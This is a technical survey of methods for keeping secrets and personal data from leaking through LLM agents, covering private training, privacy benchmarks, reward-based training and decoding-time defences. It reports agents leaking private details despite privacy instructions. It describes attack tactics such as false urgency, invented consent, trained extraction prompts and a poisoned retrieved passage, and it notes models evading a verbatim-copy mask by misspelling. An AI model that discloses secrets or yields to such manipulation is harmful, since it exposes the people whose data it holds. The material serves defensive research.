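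Suppose $S$ contains all the models that would reveal a certain phone number when asked, and training without the record containing that number has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model, because a model can guess the number by luck. At $\varepsilon = 2$, training with the record then has a chance of at most 7.4 in a million, plus $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection.

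*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) sets out the standard way to achieve this. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the change in the weights that would most improve the model's predictions), and moves the weights a little in that direction. The private version alters this in three ways:

1. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example and clips it, shortening any gradient that is longer than a limit $C$:

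$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)}$$

With the limit $C = 1$, the gradient $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. A gradient shorter than 1 stays as it is. This limits how much an unusual record, such as a lone password, can change the weights in each update.

2. It adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before dividing by the batch size $L$:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

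The noise is scaled to $C$, the most that one example can contribute, so it blurs the difference that any single example makes.

3. It keeps a running account of the privacy lost. Every step uses the data again and spends some of a fixed budget, and training has to stop when the budget runs out. Simply adding up the losses over many thousands of steps would give a uselessly large $\varepsilon$. The 2016 paper introduced a tighter method, the moments accountant, which *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) credits with proving values of $\varepsilon$ below 10 for the same algorithm.

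*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained entirely this way, with $\varepsilon \leq 2$ and $\delta \leq 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even approximate, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages. But the private model scored only 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B. Its developers compare its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that private training also needs much more computation and memory because of the separate gradients.

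VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, but a secret may appear in more than one. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. Seven copies multiply $\varepsilon$ by seven, which raises the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. That is hardly a guarantee, although the model may still not have memorised the text. Private fine-tuning has a different gap, since it does nothing about what the model memorised in its original training.

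*Machine unlearning* aims to remove something a model has already memorised. The surest method is to retrain the model without the offending record, but this takes too much compute to do often. Methods that need less compute adjust the existing weights to make the record less likely, usually while training on other text to preserve the model's other knowledge. Batan Arachchige and colleagues considered unlearning for their models but rejected it because it needs access to the weights, still takes a lot of compute, and can erase useful knowledge along with the target.

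Neither technique protects the payment key, because the key never affected the weights. A model trained with perfect differential privacy could still copy the key from its context into a message. Copying text from the context is a general skill that coding agents need, and a model can learn it without depending on any one training record.

### What counts as an improper disclosure

Most researchers studying secrets in the model's context start from contextual integrity, the theory behind NeuroFilter. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. A patient's diagnosis may pass to a specialist but not to an employer, though it is equally sensitive in both cases.

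*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a benchmark. It describes each flow by the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the *transmission principle*, meaning the method or condition of sharing. Changing any of these can change whether the flow is appropriate. In the paper's example, an agent that has read John's calendar should not tell John's manager that John is talking to other companies about a job. Sharing this would be acceptable if the agent had learned it from the transcript of a meeting that the manager attended.

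The benchmark has 493 cases, drawn from American privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowd workers. Shao and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand each into a short story and then into a simulated record of an agent's work, which stops just before the final email or post. The model being tested writes that message. The leak rate is the share of cases in which the message reveals at least one sensitive item.

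PrivacyLens asked models outright whether each disclosure would be acceptable. GPT-4 answered these questions well, but as an agent it leaked sensitive information in 25.7% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy. It could apparently recognise an improper disclosure and still make it. This is the best argument for training, because if the model already knows the norm, training only has to make it follow it.

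Newer models do better, but they still leak secrets when told to protect privacy. In a separate test by Tamber and colleagues, a prompt that stressed privacy cut GPT-5.5's leak rate from 23.3% to 14.5% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 34.1% to 22.8%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which other models had leaked. Low rates can also rise with repeated use. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) found that GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, and to 25.1% when each prompt ran five times. Prompts about privacy tended to make models share everything or nothing.

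### Rewarding the right disclosures

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train the judgement directly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives the details. The team used GPT-4 to write 729 examples in fields such as healthcare, finance and family life. Each contains a task, some information that the task requires, and some that the model should withhold, all mixed together without labels. The model first reasons about whether each personal detail is appropriate to share, and then writes its answer. A simple program searches the answer for keywords. If $A$ is the set of required keywords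 and $D$ the set of restricted ones, the reward is

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

The model writes several answers to each task, and training reinforces those that score above their average. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

Training with this reward can favour an answer that leaks over one that doesn't. In a task with four required keywords and five restricted ones, an answer with all four required keywords and one restricted one scores $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, while an answer that leaks nothing but omits one required keyword scores 0.75. That may be reasonable when the leak is an unnecessary detail about a dinner guest, but not when it is a payment key. Lan reports that changing the weights on the two terms shifts the balance between privacy and usefulness, so a developer could penalise leaks more heavily.

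The team trained on 590 of the examples, then tested the models on PrivacyLens, where the context is much longer and involves tools. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports the results, with helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Model | Leak rate: original | With reasoning prompt | With prompt and training | Helpfulness: original | With reasoning prompt | With prompt and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
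| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training helped both Qwen models beyond what the prompt alone achieved. For Mistral, most of the reduction in leaks came from the prompt, which also made the model much less helpful. Training restored its helpfulness but slightly increased leaks. Llama's overall leak rate barely changed, but the rate among its helpful responses fell from 38.9% to 29.4%. Impressively, training on fewer than 600 short, artificial examples carried over to a very different benchmark. Still, three of the four trained models leaked in about a third of cases.

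Other groups have since retrained models with the same reward and found smaller gains, or gains that came with less complete answers. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B's leak rate on PrivacyLens fell from 46.9% to 40.0%, while Olmo 3 7B Instruct leaked slightly more after training. That study used a different judge model from the original work and updated only a small part of the model during training. Tamber and colleagues found on their own benchmark that the reward cut Qwen3 8B's leak rate from 74.6% to 42.9%, but the share of answers missing something the task needed rose from 41.2% to 54.2%, so part of the drop in leaks came from the model saying less.

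Both groups propose replacements. *It Takes Two* borrows an idea from differential privacy, which makes a trained model nearly insensitive to any one training record. The equivalent for an agent would be insensitivity to the information in its context that it should not disclose. Let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over outputs, $T$ the task, and $A$ and $D$ the allowed and disallowed information. Ideally,

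$$\pi(\cdot \mid A, D, T) = \pi(\cdot \mid A, T)$$

so the model writes exactly what it would have written had it never seen $D$. Training towards this equation directly made the model less useful, because it specifies what to ignore without indicating what to do with the rest. The method that worked uses two temporary "teachers", which are the same model with extra text in its context. One reads explanations of why each allowed item matters to the task, and the other reads explanations of why each disallowed item should stay private. The student learns to favour tokens that both teachers consider likely. On a benchmark where personal details accumulate over 48 tasks, the original model had improperly revealed about 26% of them by the end. A model trained with Lan's reward had revealed about 21%, and the two-teacher version less than 5%.

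Unlike differential privacy, this comes with no guarantee. The equation is a target, and the researchers leave hostile instructions for future work.

Tamber and colleagues use human judgments instead of a keyword search. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared pairs of agent responses and marked what each one leaked or left out. During training, an LLM judge scores new responses using the annotations for that task. This training cut the leak rate of Nemotron 3 Nano, a four-billion-parameter model, from 56.1% to 28.6% without increasing omissions. Still, only 32.6% of its answers neither leaked nor omitted anything important, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.5 without special training.

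The annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether a response leaked information, so for personal information there is often no settled answer for a model to learn. Payment keys are a simpler case, since few people would defend posting one in a public ticket. But the argument that only the model can judge is also weaker for keys, because a company can often list the permitted recipients in advance.

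### Learning from failed runs

Many companies rent a model they can't retrain. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead training a small second model to advise the first.

Their simulations have three agents. One gives another some personal data, and a third tries to get it. The middle agent should pass on the items needed for coordination, such as a meeting time, and withhold the rest, such as an ID number. Wen and colleagues compared three defences for the middle agent:

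- *Prompting* adds fixed privacy instructions at the start.
- *Guarding* has a second model approve or block each outgoing message.
- *Instructing* has a second model read each new tool result, such as an incoming email, and write specific advice before the agent acts, for example to decline the request for a credit score.

With no defence, the agent protected 35.5% of the private items. Prompting raised this to 48.1%, guarding to 47.0% and instructing to 75.9%. One weakness of the guard models was that they classed passing on private data as acceptable because nobody had blocked the data from reaching the agent.

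An automated search for better attacks then found tactics such as false urgency and invented consent, and protection under instructing dropped to 38.1%. Wen and colleagues used these failures as training material. They found the point in each failed run where the agent first leaked, cut the run there, and removed the advice that had failed to prevent it. From this frozen starting point, the instructor writes new advice and the agent takes one more action. The reward depends on what the agent then shares. If $N_s$ items are shareable, and the agent shares $n_s$ of those and $n_u$ private ones, the score is

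$$\text{AD} = \frac{2n_s}{n_s + n_u + N_s}$$

An agent that shares both of two shareable items and nothing else scores 1. If it also leaks one private item, it scores 0.8.

They trained the instructor, a four-billion-parameter model, on 185 failed runs from 15 scenarios. They trained a guard on the same material and used an automatic method to rewrite the fixed prompt. They then tested everything on 100 new scenarios and, in the original 15, searched for new attacks on each improved defence.

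| Defence after improvement | Private items protected, new scenarios | Shareable items shared, new scenarios | Private items protected, fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 85.1% | 82.7% | 55.1% |
| Guarding | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.3% |
| Instructing | 94.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% |

Before training, the same instructor protected 70.0% of private items in the new scenarios, and 81.6% of shareable items were shared. Training therefore improved privacy a great deal and hardly changed helpfulness. The guard became less helpful because it could only block messages. When it blocked one that mixed private and shareable details, the agent often kept resending the message and eventually gave up.

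The rewritten prompt came surprisingly close on the new scenarios, given that it changed no weights. The benefit of training the instructor is clearest under attack. An instructor has to run whenever new information arrives, so this approach loses the advantage of adding no computation at runtime.

The choice of reward mattered as much as the method. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only privacy, the instructor protected 97.4% of private items, but the agent shared only 48.0% of the shareable ones. The extreme form of this is suppression, in which a model avoids a protected value even when the task calls for it. Rewarding the combined score from the start protected only 45.0% of private items, so they had to train for privacy first and then switch to the combined score.

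### When the other side is trying to find out

An agent can leak a secret without stating it. A tenant's agent that keeps asking about rents just under $2,000 reveals something about the tenant's budget, and a search for the budget figure would not catch the leak. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for situations like this, where the other party has a reason to probe.

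After each of the agent's replies, a second LLM plays the opponent. It hasn't seen the private information, and it writes down whatever it can infer from the conversation. A judge model compares these inferences with the real secrets and produces a leakage score $L$ between 0 and 1, in which serious secrets count for more. Another score, $U$, measures how far the reply advanced the user's goal. The reward is

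$$R = U - 0.5L$$

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin 8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

For comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 19.3% on leakage and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11.3%, both without special training. Privacy and usefulness improved together here, which makes sense in a negotiation, where revealing your budget tends to get you a worse deal. The improvement might not carry over to tasks where secrecy and usefulness conflict.

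The opponent was important to the training. When Huang and colleagues left out its inferences and had the judge check replies directly against the list of secrets, leakage in Qwen3 4B was 22.6 percentage points higher. The trained models also kept more than 80% of their improvement when tested against an opponent built on a different LLM. They did not seem to be protecting secrets by lying, since false or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, about as often as before training.

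The remaining leaks mostly came from agents saying too much. An agent would deflect a question, then support a legitimate request with a private fact nobody had asked for. The test covered only one reply at a time, and the opponent never learned from its failures. Raghav's simulated agents often refused several times before giving in, so a low leak rate on one reply is weak evidence that an agent will still keep the secret by the twentieth.

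### How far a trained habit can be trusted

Researchers have barely tested whether the habit works on every channel. Lan's reward depends only on the final answer, and the method has the model go through each personal detail in its reasoning first, so the model may write out information there that it then withholds from the answer. If the system logs the reasoning, as many do, the training could move the leak from the answer to the log. *It Takes Two* tests only final responses and assumes that the reasoning stays private. The extra reasoning also takes time, even though generating each token takes no longer than before.

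It is also unclear whether models trained this way would keep passwords and keys secret. The training data in these studies is about people and negotiations, with secrets such as medical histories, credit scores and budgets. A model that has learned not to tell an employer about an illness might still put a database password in a bug report.

The main objection to training is that, on its own, it makes a leak less likely but can't rule it out, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Small risks also add up across tasks, as they do along a chain of agents. A 1% risk of a leak per task becomes a 63% risk of at least one leak over 100 independent tasks.

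Defenders of training can reply that most security controls in use today have the same limitation. In CTIGuardian, for example, Batan Arachchige and colleagues protected the fine-tuned models by adding an LLM that screens prompts and removes sensitive items from the output. With GPT-4o mini, the screening step missed 10.4% of harmful prompts on one dataset and 4.3% on the other, and with Mistral 7B it missed 20.1% and 16.8%. Even with both steps in place, some port numbers and software versions got through. Companies use filters like these because they reduce leaks, and a trained model is worth having for the same reason.

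The reply is more convincing for accidental leaks than for attacks, since even Wen and colleagues' trained instructor let through about a fifth of the private items under new attacks. It is also weaker for keys than for personal facts, because an exact search catches every verbatim copy of a known key, but no test can cover every situation in which a trained model might repeat it.

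## The case for changing how tokens are chosen

Everything an LLM writes passes through the sampler, the software that picks its tokens. One change to the sampler can therefore affect final answers, tool calls, messages to other agents and notes saved to memory. An operator can make this change without retraining the model and can adjust its strictness for each request. Some methods also provide a mathematical guarantee about how much the output can reveal.

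Even with decoding controls, a secret can get out without the model writing it. A shell command that uploads `.env.production` contains the file's name but not the key, and the 13,000 screenshots on GitHub were images. The operator also needs access to the logits. *InvisibleInk* (2025), a paper on private text generation, lists DeepSeek, Llama 3 and Mistral among the open models that provide this access. A company that rents a hosted model usually has to accept the provider's sampler. The main studies tested these methods on predicting hidden words, rewriting documents and answering questions, not on agents that call tools.

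### Mixing in random tokens

The simplest method makes every choice a little more random. Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, proposed blending the next-token distribution $q$ with the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/V$:

$$q' = \lambda q + (1-\lambda) u$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the model writes as usual, and at $\lambda = 0$ it writes gibberish.

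Suppose the payment key is 12 tokens long and the agent copies each token correctly with probability 0.99. It then copies the whole key correctly with probability $0.99^{12}$, or about 89%. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the probability of each correct token falls to $0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$ (the uniform part adds almost nothing), and the probability of copying the whole key correctly falls to $0.891^{12}$, or about 25%.

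That is a large reduction, but the sampler now draws one token in ten at random from the entire vocabulary in everything the agent writes. Only about 4% of 30-token shell commands would contain no random tokens. A 25% chance of leaking a live key is also far too high, and getting it below 1% would mean drawing about 31% of tokens at random.

Majmudar and colleagues tried the method on an easier task. They took 125,000 passages from the training data of a two-billion-parameter model, hid 15% of the tokens and had the model fill them in. They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between, so lower is better. At $\lambda = 0.7$, perplexity was more than 40% higher than without noise, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ they considered the model unusable. The method adds almost no computation.

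The obvious improvement is to change how tokens are chosen only where a secret might leak. The later methods differ mainly in how they find those places.

### Adding noise where the model is unsure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, designed their method (PAD) for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and puts them in the model's context. At each step PAD does the following:

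1. It clips the logits. If the list of logits $\mathbf{s}_t$, treated as a vector, is longer than a limit $C$, PAD shrinks it to that length:

$$\bar{\mathbf{s}}_t = \mathbf{s}_t \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \mathbf{s}_t \rVert}\right)$$

2. It checks the model's confidence. If the top token's probability exceeds one threshold, and its lead over the runner-up in logits exceeds another, PAD adds only minimal noise.

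3. Otherwise it adds random noise from a bell curve to every logit, with standard deviation

$$\sigma_t = \sigma_{\text{base}} \cdot c_t \cdot r_t \cdot 3$$

Here $r_t = \max(0.4,\ 1/(1+\ln(1+m_t)))$, where $m_t$ is the top token's lead, so the noise shrinks as the lead grows. The factor $c_t$ rises with the normalised entropy and is larger near the start of the answer.

This rule is badly suited to keys. PRISM treats low entropy as a warning that the model is copying, whereas PAD treats confidence as a sign of safety. Wang and colleagues base PAD's assumption on research into memorised training data, where uncertain passages carried the most risk. But the payment key's tokens, at a probability of 0.99, would probably pass the check in step 2 and get minimal noise. Even if they failed it, their lead of at least 4.6 would push $r_t$ down to its floor of 0.4.

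The experiment used prose instead of keys. The researchers gave two open models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, 250 prompts for each of three document collections. Two collections contained conversations between patients and doctors, and the third contained Enron emails. Each prompt asked the model to repeat its context. The system retrieved three documents per prompt, or 750 per collection, and the researchers counted how many the model reproduced word for word.

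| Model and collection | No defence | Equal noise everywhere | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, HealthCareMagic | 167 | 112 | 107 |
| Pythia, iCliniq | 99 | 81 | 76 |
| Pythia, Enron | 117 | 111 | 110 |
| Llama 2, HealthCareMagic | 167 | 125 | 120 |
| Llama 2, iCliniq | 173 | 95 | 85 |
| Llama 2, Enron | 226 | 162 | 158 |

PAD reduced copying in all six cases, by between 6% and 51%. But noise applied equally at every step achieved about nine tenths of the total reduction, so the elaborate targeting contributed little. (Wang and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the number of prompts that caused copying, which fell from 264 to 127 in the first case. It can't be a count of prompts, since there were only 250.)

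Wang and colleagues also report that PAD's text had lower perplexity than undefended text. They suggest that this is because the copied fragments contained many oddities to which a language model assigns low probability. Fluent text can have low perplexity without answering the question. In the published examples, PAD's answers are general descriptions of a disease that make little visible use of the retrieved documents. PAD needs no extra runs of the model. Wang and colleagues call the added computation minimal but give no timings.

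*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* provides better evidence for selective noise. The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of the model Qwen3-8B and asked it for lists of random even numbers. The PIN slightly changed which numbers the model favoured, so someone with a copy of the model could score candidate PINs by how likely each one made the lists. With about 20 lists per PIN, this method identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, even though the researchers had discarded every list containing the PIN or a near copy of it.

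They then added noise to the logits of the 22 tokens used for writing numbers. The number of PINs recovered fell from four of six to one, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6%. Adding the same noise to every token's logit more than doubled perplexity. Six PINs is a small sample, and the noisy runs also used a lower-precision copy of the model. But the difference in text quality is large, and it came from selecting tokens by what they are rather than by how confident the model is.

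### Comparing the model with and without the secret

A more direct way to find the risky steps is to measure how much the secret changes the model's next-token prediction. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) does this by running the model twice, with and without the secret. It adapts an idea from *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024), which used it to protect training data.

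First, a tagger marks the sensitive text in the context, and software makes a public copy with underscores in its place. At each step the model computes one distribution from the full context, $p_{\text{priv}}$, and one from the public copy, $p_{\text{pub}}$. The sampler draws from a blend:

$$p_{\text{out}} = \lambda\, p_{\text{priv}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{pub}}$$

This looks like uniform mixing, but the public distribution is a sensible one, and $\lambda$ changes at every step. The software picks the largest $\lambda$ that keeps the blend within a fixed distance $b$ of the public distribution. The distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2, measured in both directions:

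$$D_2(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \ln \sum_i \frac{P_i^2}{Q_i}$$

When the agent is writing a sentence that has nothing to do with the key, the two distributions are nearly the same, $\lambda$ stays close to 1, and the text is unaffected. Now suppose the agent starts to write out the key, and the full context gives the next key token a probability of 0.99 while the public copy gives it, say, 0.00001. With $b = 0.01$, the largest permitted $\lambda$ is about 0.0003, so the key token's probability also falls to about 0.0003, and the chance of writing all 12 tokens is practically zero.

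Thareja and colleagues tested DP-Fusion on document rewriting. Qwen 2.5 7B paraphrased 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had marked eight types of private information. An attacker who knew the model's weights and the rest of the document then used the paraphrase to try to pick a missing name, date or code from five candidates. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

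| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Paraphrase of the redacted document | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| Uniform mixing, 10% noise | 3.96 | 66.0% |
| Uniform mixing, 90% noise | 14.15 | 15.7% |
| DP-Fusion, $b = 0.01$ | 1.46 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, $b = 0.10$ | 1.43 | 29.3% |

With 10% noise, uniform mixing ruined the text but didn't hinder the attacker. The sample output is a jumble of English, Chinese and bits of code but still includes the court's full application number. An attacker who only has to choose among five candidates doesn't need an intact copy, because the 90% of tokens that aren't noise still provide evidence.

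DP-Fusion did far better than uniform mixing but hardly better than deleting the private text before paraphrasing. Asked which paraphrase kept more of the original's information, GPT-4o mini chose DP-Fusion's over the redacted version 45% of the time at the strict setting and 56% at the looser one. Thareja and colleagues explain that these documents contain few private tokens (about 16% of the characters), so DP-Fusion has little to preserve.

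On 181 medical reports, where 56% of the characters were private, the gap was much wider. Redaction scored 0.50 for similarity in meaning to the original, DP-Fusion with $b = 10$ scored 0.83, and a paraphrase of the full text scored 0.84. The attack succeeded 17.4% of the time against DP-Fusion and 69.1% against the full paraphrase. These results are impressive, but the attack may have been a weak test, since it did worse than guessing against the redacted reports (11.9%). The mathematical guarantee is also meaningless at $b = 10$.

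DP-Fusion's protection depends on how well the tagger finds private text. When an automatic tagger replaced the human labels on the court cases, it missed many codes, and the attack on DP-Fusion succeeded 38.3% of the time even at the strict setting. The same attack succeeded 51.2% of the time against redaction, so DP-Fusion protects better when the tagger misses items. For each token, DP-Fusion runs the model once per type of private information and once on the public copy, which came to nine runs in the court experiment. These runs can happen at the same time, so the user waits about as long as before, but the operator needs much more computing power. A simpler version treats all private text as one group and needs only two runs per token.

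Thareja and colleagues also used the method against prompt injection, by tagging a retrieved passage that an attacker had poisoned. An instruction in the passage made the undefended model repeat a planted phrase in 51.2% of 1,000 attempts, but the model never repeated it when $b$ was 1 or less.

DP-Fusion would block an agent's useful copying as firmly as it blocks leaks. The payment provider's software requires the exact key, which the public distribution almost never produces.

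### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees all build on differential privacy or a closely related definition, so they limit how much the output can depend on some piece of data. They differ in which data they cover, who observes the output and how much of it the observer sees.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the last of these most clearly. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a large model in the cloud sees only the question or a redacted version of the document. The device shifts the cloud model's probabilities towards what the document supports, then picks the next token. The system measures each shift in *nats* (units of information, each about 1.44 bits) and counts it against a budget for the answer. When the budget is used up, the device stops shifting the probabilities.

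| Method | What the guarantee limits | Assumed observer | Over many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixing | The influence of one training record | Can query the model freely but doesn't have its weights | $\varepsilon$ grows with every token |
| PAD | The influence of one retrieved document, only at steps that received the larger noise | Sends prompts and reads responses | $\varepsilon$ grows with every protected step |
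| DP-Fusion | The influence of the tagged text | Has the weights and the untagged text, and reads the output | $\varepsilon$ grows with every token |
| Ledger of Yuan and colleagues | The influence of the private document, beyond what the approved public version reveals | The cloud provider, even a malicious one | Budgets add up across answers |

The numbers matter more than the existence of a proof. For uniform mixing over $T$ tokens, Majmudar and colleagues prove that

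$$\varepsilon = T \ln\left(\frac{1 + (V-1)\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

With their vocabulary of 150,000 and $\lambda = 0.9$, $\varepsilon$ is 14.1 for a single token. One training record could therefore make a token 1.35 million times more likely without violating the guarantee. To bring $\varepsilon$ down to 1 for one token, the model would have to choose only about one token in 87,000, with the rest picked at random.

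PAD's guarantee is weaker in a different way, because the amount of noise depends on the private text. Wang and colleagues therefore present $\varepsilon$ as an account of the noise actually used, not as a bound that holds for every input. Their formulas also imply large values of $\varepsilon$. For a vocabulary of 32,000, no token can reach a probability of one half after clipping unless $C$ is at least 10.4, and at their settings the noise has a standard deviation of at most 4.5. Each protected token then adds more than 10 to $\varepsilon$. High-confidence steps, which probably include those that copy a key, have no guarantee.

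For the two-run version of DP-Fusion, the bound on $T$ tokens simplifies to

$$\varepsilon = 2bT + \ln(1/\delta)$$

Thareja and colleagues use $\delta = 0.001$. At the strict setting of $b = 0.01$, a 900-token document gives $18 + 6.9 = 24.9$, which lets an observer's chance of guessing the secret rise by a factor of $e^{24.9}$, or about 65 billion. This gives no protection to a six-digit code, which anyone can guess one time in a million. A random 128-bit key has $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so even 65 billion times the original chance of guessing it is negligible. For such a key, the guarantee therefore limits the observer's chance to about $\delta$, or one in a thousand.

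But the guarantee weakens as the agent keeps writing. After about 4,100 tokens, the formula no longer rules out an attacker identifying even the 128-bit key with certainty, and an agent can write that much in one task. The actual loss may be much smaller. In the court experiment, Thareja and colleagues found that the measured privacy loss stayed below the theoretical limit and eventually levelled off.

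Yuan and colleagues also found better results than the proof guarantees. They hid a random six-digit code in documents and asked for it 48 times. Without a budget, the answer contained the code 46 times, and with a budget of 4 or 16 nats it never did. The 16-nat budget guarantees nothing here, because the code holds only $\ln 10^6 = 13.8$ nats. At 4 nats, the proof caps the chance of guessing the code at 34%. Lowering that cap to one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats.

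Budgets also limit what the system can do. On school maths problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, the two models together solved 77% with no budget and 1% with a budget of 16 nats, because the working has to include the numbers. When the cloud model instead wrote a program without seeing the numbers, and the device ran it on the real ones, the system solved 69% and revealed nothing.

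### Rewinding to where the leak began

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backtracking for Privacy Protection in Large Language Models*, give up on guarantees and intervene only when the model has begun to disclose something. Their method has four steps:

1. Before the answer begins, an LLM lists the private details in the retrieved documents, such as names and occupations.
2. As the model writes, software compares each token with the list. If the token could be part of a listed item, the model writes a few tokens ahead and the software looks for an exact match.
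3. If there is a match, an LLM works backwards through the preceding text, apparently the last 15 tokens in groups of five. It labels each group as neutral, as avoiding private content or as tending towards a leak.
4. The LLM rewrites the text from the first group that tends towards a leak, and the model continues from there.

In the paper's example, the model is about to reveal that a woman is an "AI developer". The software goes back to the point where the model introduced a summary of her situation, and the new version says that she works in technology. Replacing only the words "AI developer" would have kept the wording that led up to her job title.

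To help with step 3, the researchers had GPT-4o write many examples of each label and averaged their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The label $v$ then gets a starting probability based on how similar its average $E_v$ is to the embedding $E(o)$ of the group:

$$P(v \mid o) = \frac{e^{\cos(E(o),\, E_v)}}{\sum_{u} e^{\cos(E(o),\, E_u)}}$$

This is only a nudge. If the similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the favourite gets 38%.

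Yao and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on answering questions using retrieved cases. The data consisted of 5,000 medical and investment questions with personal details, many of them synthetic. They used reinforcement learning to train another model to write prompts that extract those details, and ran 1,500 attack queries. An attack succeeded if it obtained at least one private detail. The usefulness score runs from 0 (a model with no retrieved documents) to 1 (unprotected retrieval).

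| Defence | Attack success, 7B | Usefulness, 7B | Attack success, 14B | Usefulness, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 1.00 | 98.4% | 1.00 |
| Privacy instructions | 74.1% | 0.96 | 71.2% | 0.98 |
| Masking listed items afterwards | 33.4% | 0.56 | 35.5% | 0.69 |
| Cleaning the documents first | 34.3% | 0.57 | 33.7% | 0.70 |
| Adaptive Backtracking | 21.3% | 0.83 | 24.3% | 0.92 |

Adaptive Backtracking stopped more attacks than masking items from the same kind of list afterwards, and did much less damage to the answers. However, on the larger model, 8.6% of attacks obtained every private detail in a document with Adaptive Backtracking, compared with 5.9% under masking and 2.1% when the documents had been cleaned.

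At least one attack in five still succeeded against Adaptive Backtracking, probably because the LLM that extracts details for the list missed some or the model reworded them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with disguised leaks. The list would be more reliable for a company's own keys, since the company can supply the exact values. However, the attacker had trained only against a model with privacy instructions. An attacker that trained against Adaptive Backtracking would presumably learn to ask for details in forms the list doesn't contain.

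Every alarm requires several more LLM calls, but there are no timings to show how much delay they add. Rewinding also can't retract text a user has already seen, so a chat service would have to hold back at least the last 20 or so tokens.

### Forbidding tokens outright

All the methods so far are soft constraints or, in the case of Adaptive Backtracking, repairs. If $B$ is the set of forbidden tokens at some step, a hard mask sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others:

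$$p'_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in B \\ \dfrac{p_i}{1 - \sum_{j \in B} p_j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a mask of this kind to stop models from reciting their training data. Before the model chooses each token, the mask removes any that would complete a sequence of a certain length, such as ten tokens, that also occurs in the training data. The software stores these sequences in a *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure that sometimes gives a false match but never misses a real one. For 800 gigabytes of training text, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes when it held only sequences that occurred more than once. The researchers found no loss in the model's performance on other tasks.

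The mask ensures that no listed sequence can appear. But without being told to, the models got around it by misspelling a word, changing the spacing or writing "&" for "and", and then kept reciting. The formula shows why. If the forbidden token had a probability of 0.99, the remaining tokens share 0.01, and the mask multiplies each of their probabilities by 100. A near-identical alternative that had a probability of 0.006 now has 0.6.

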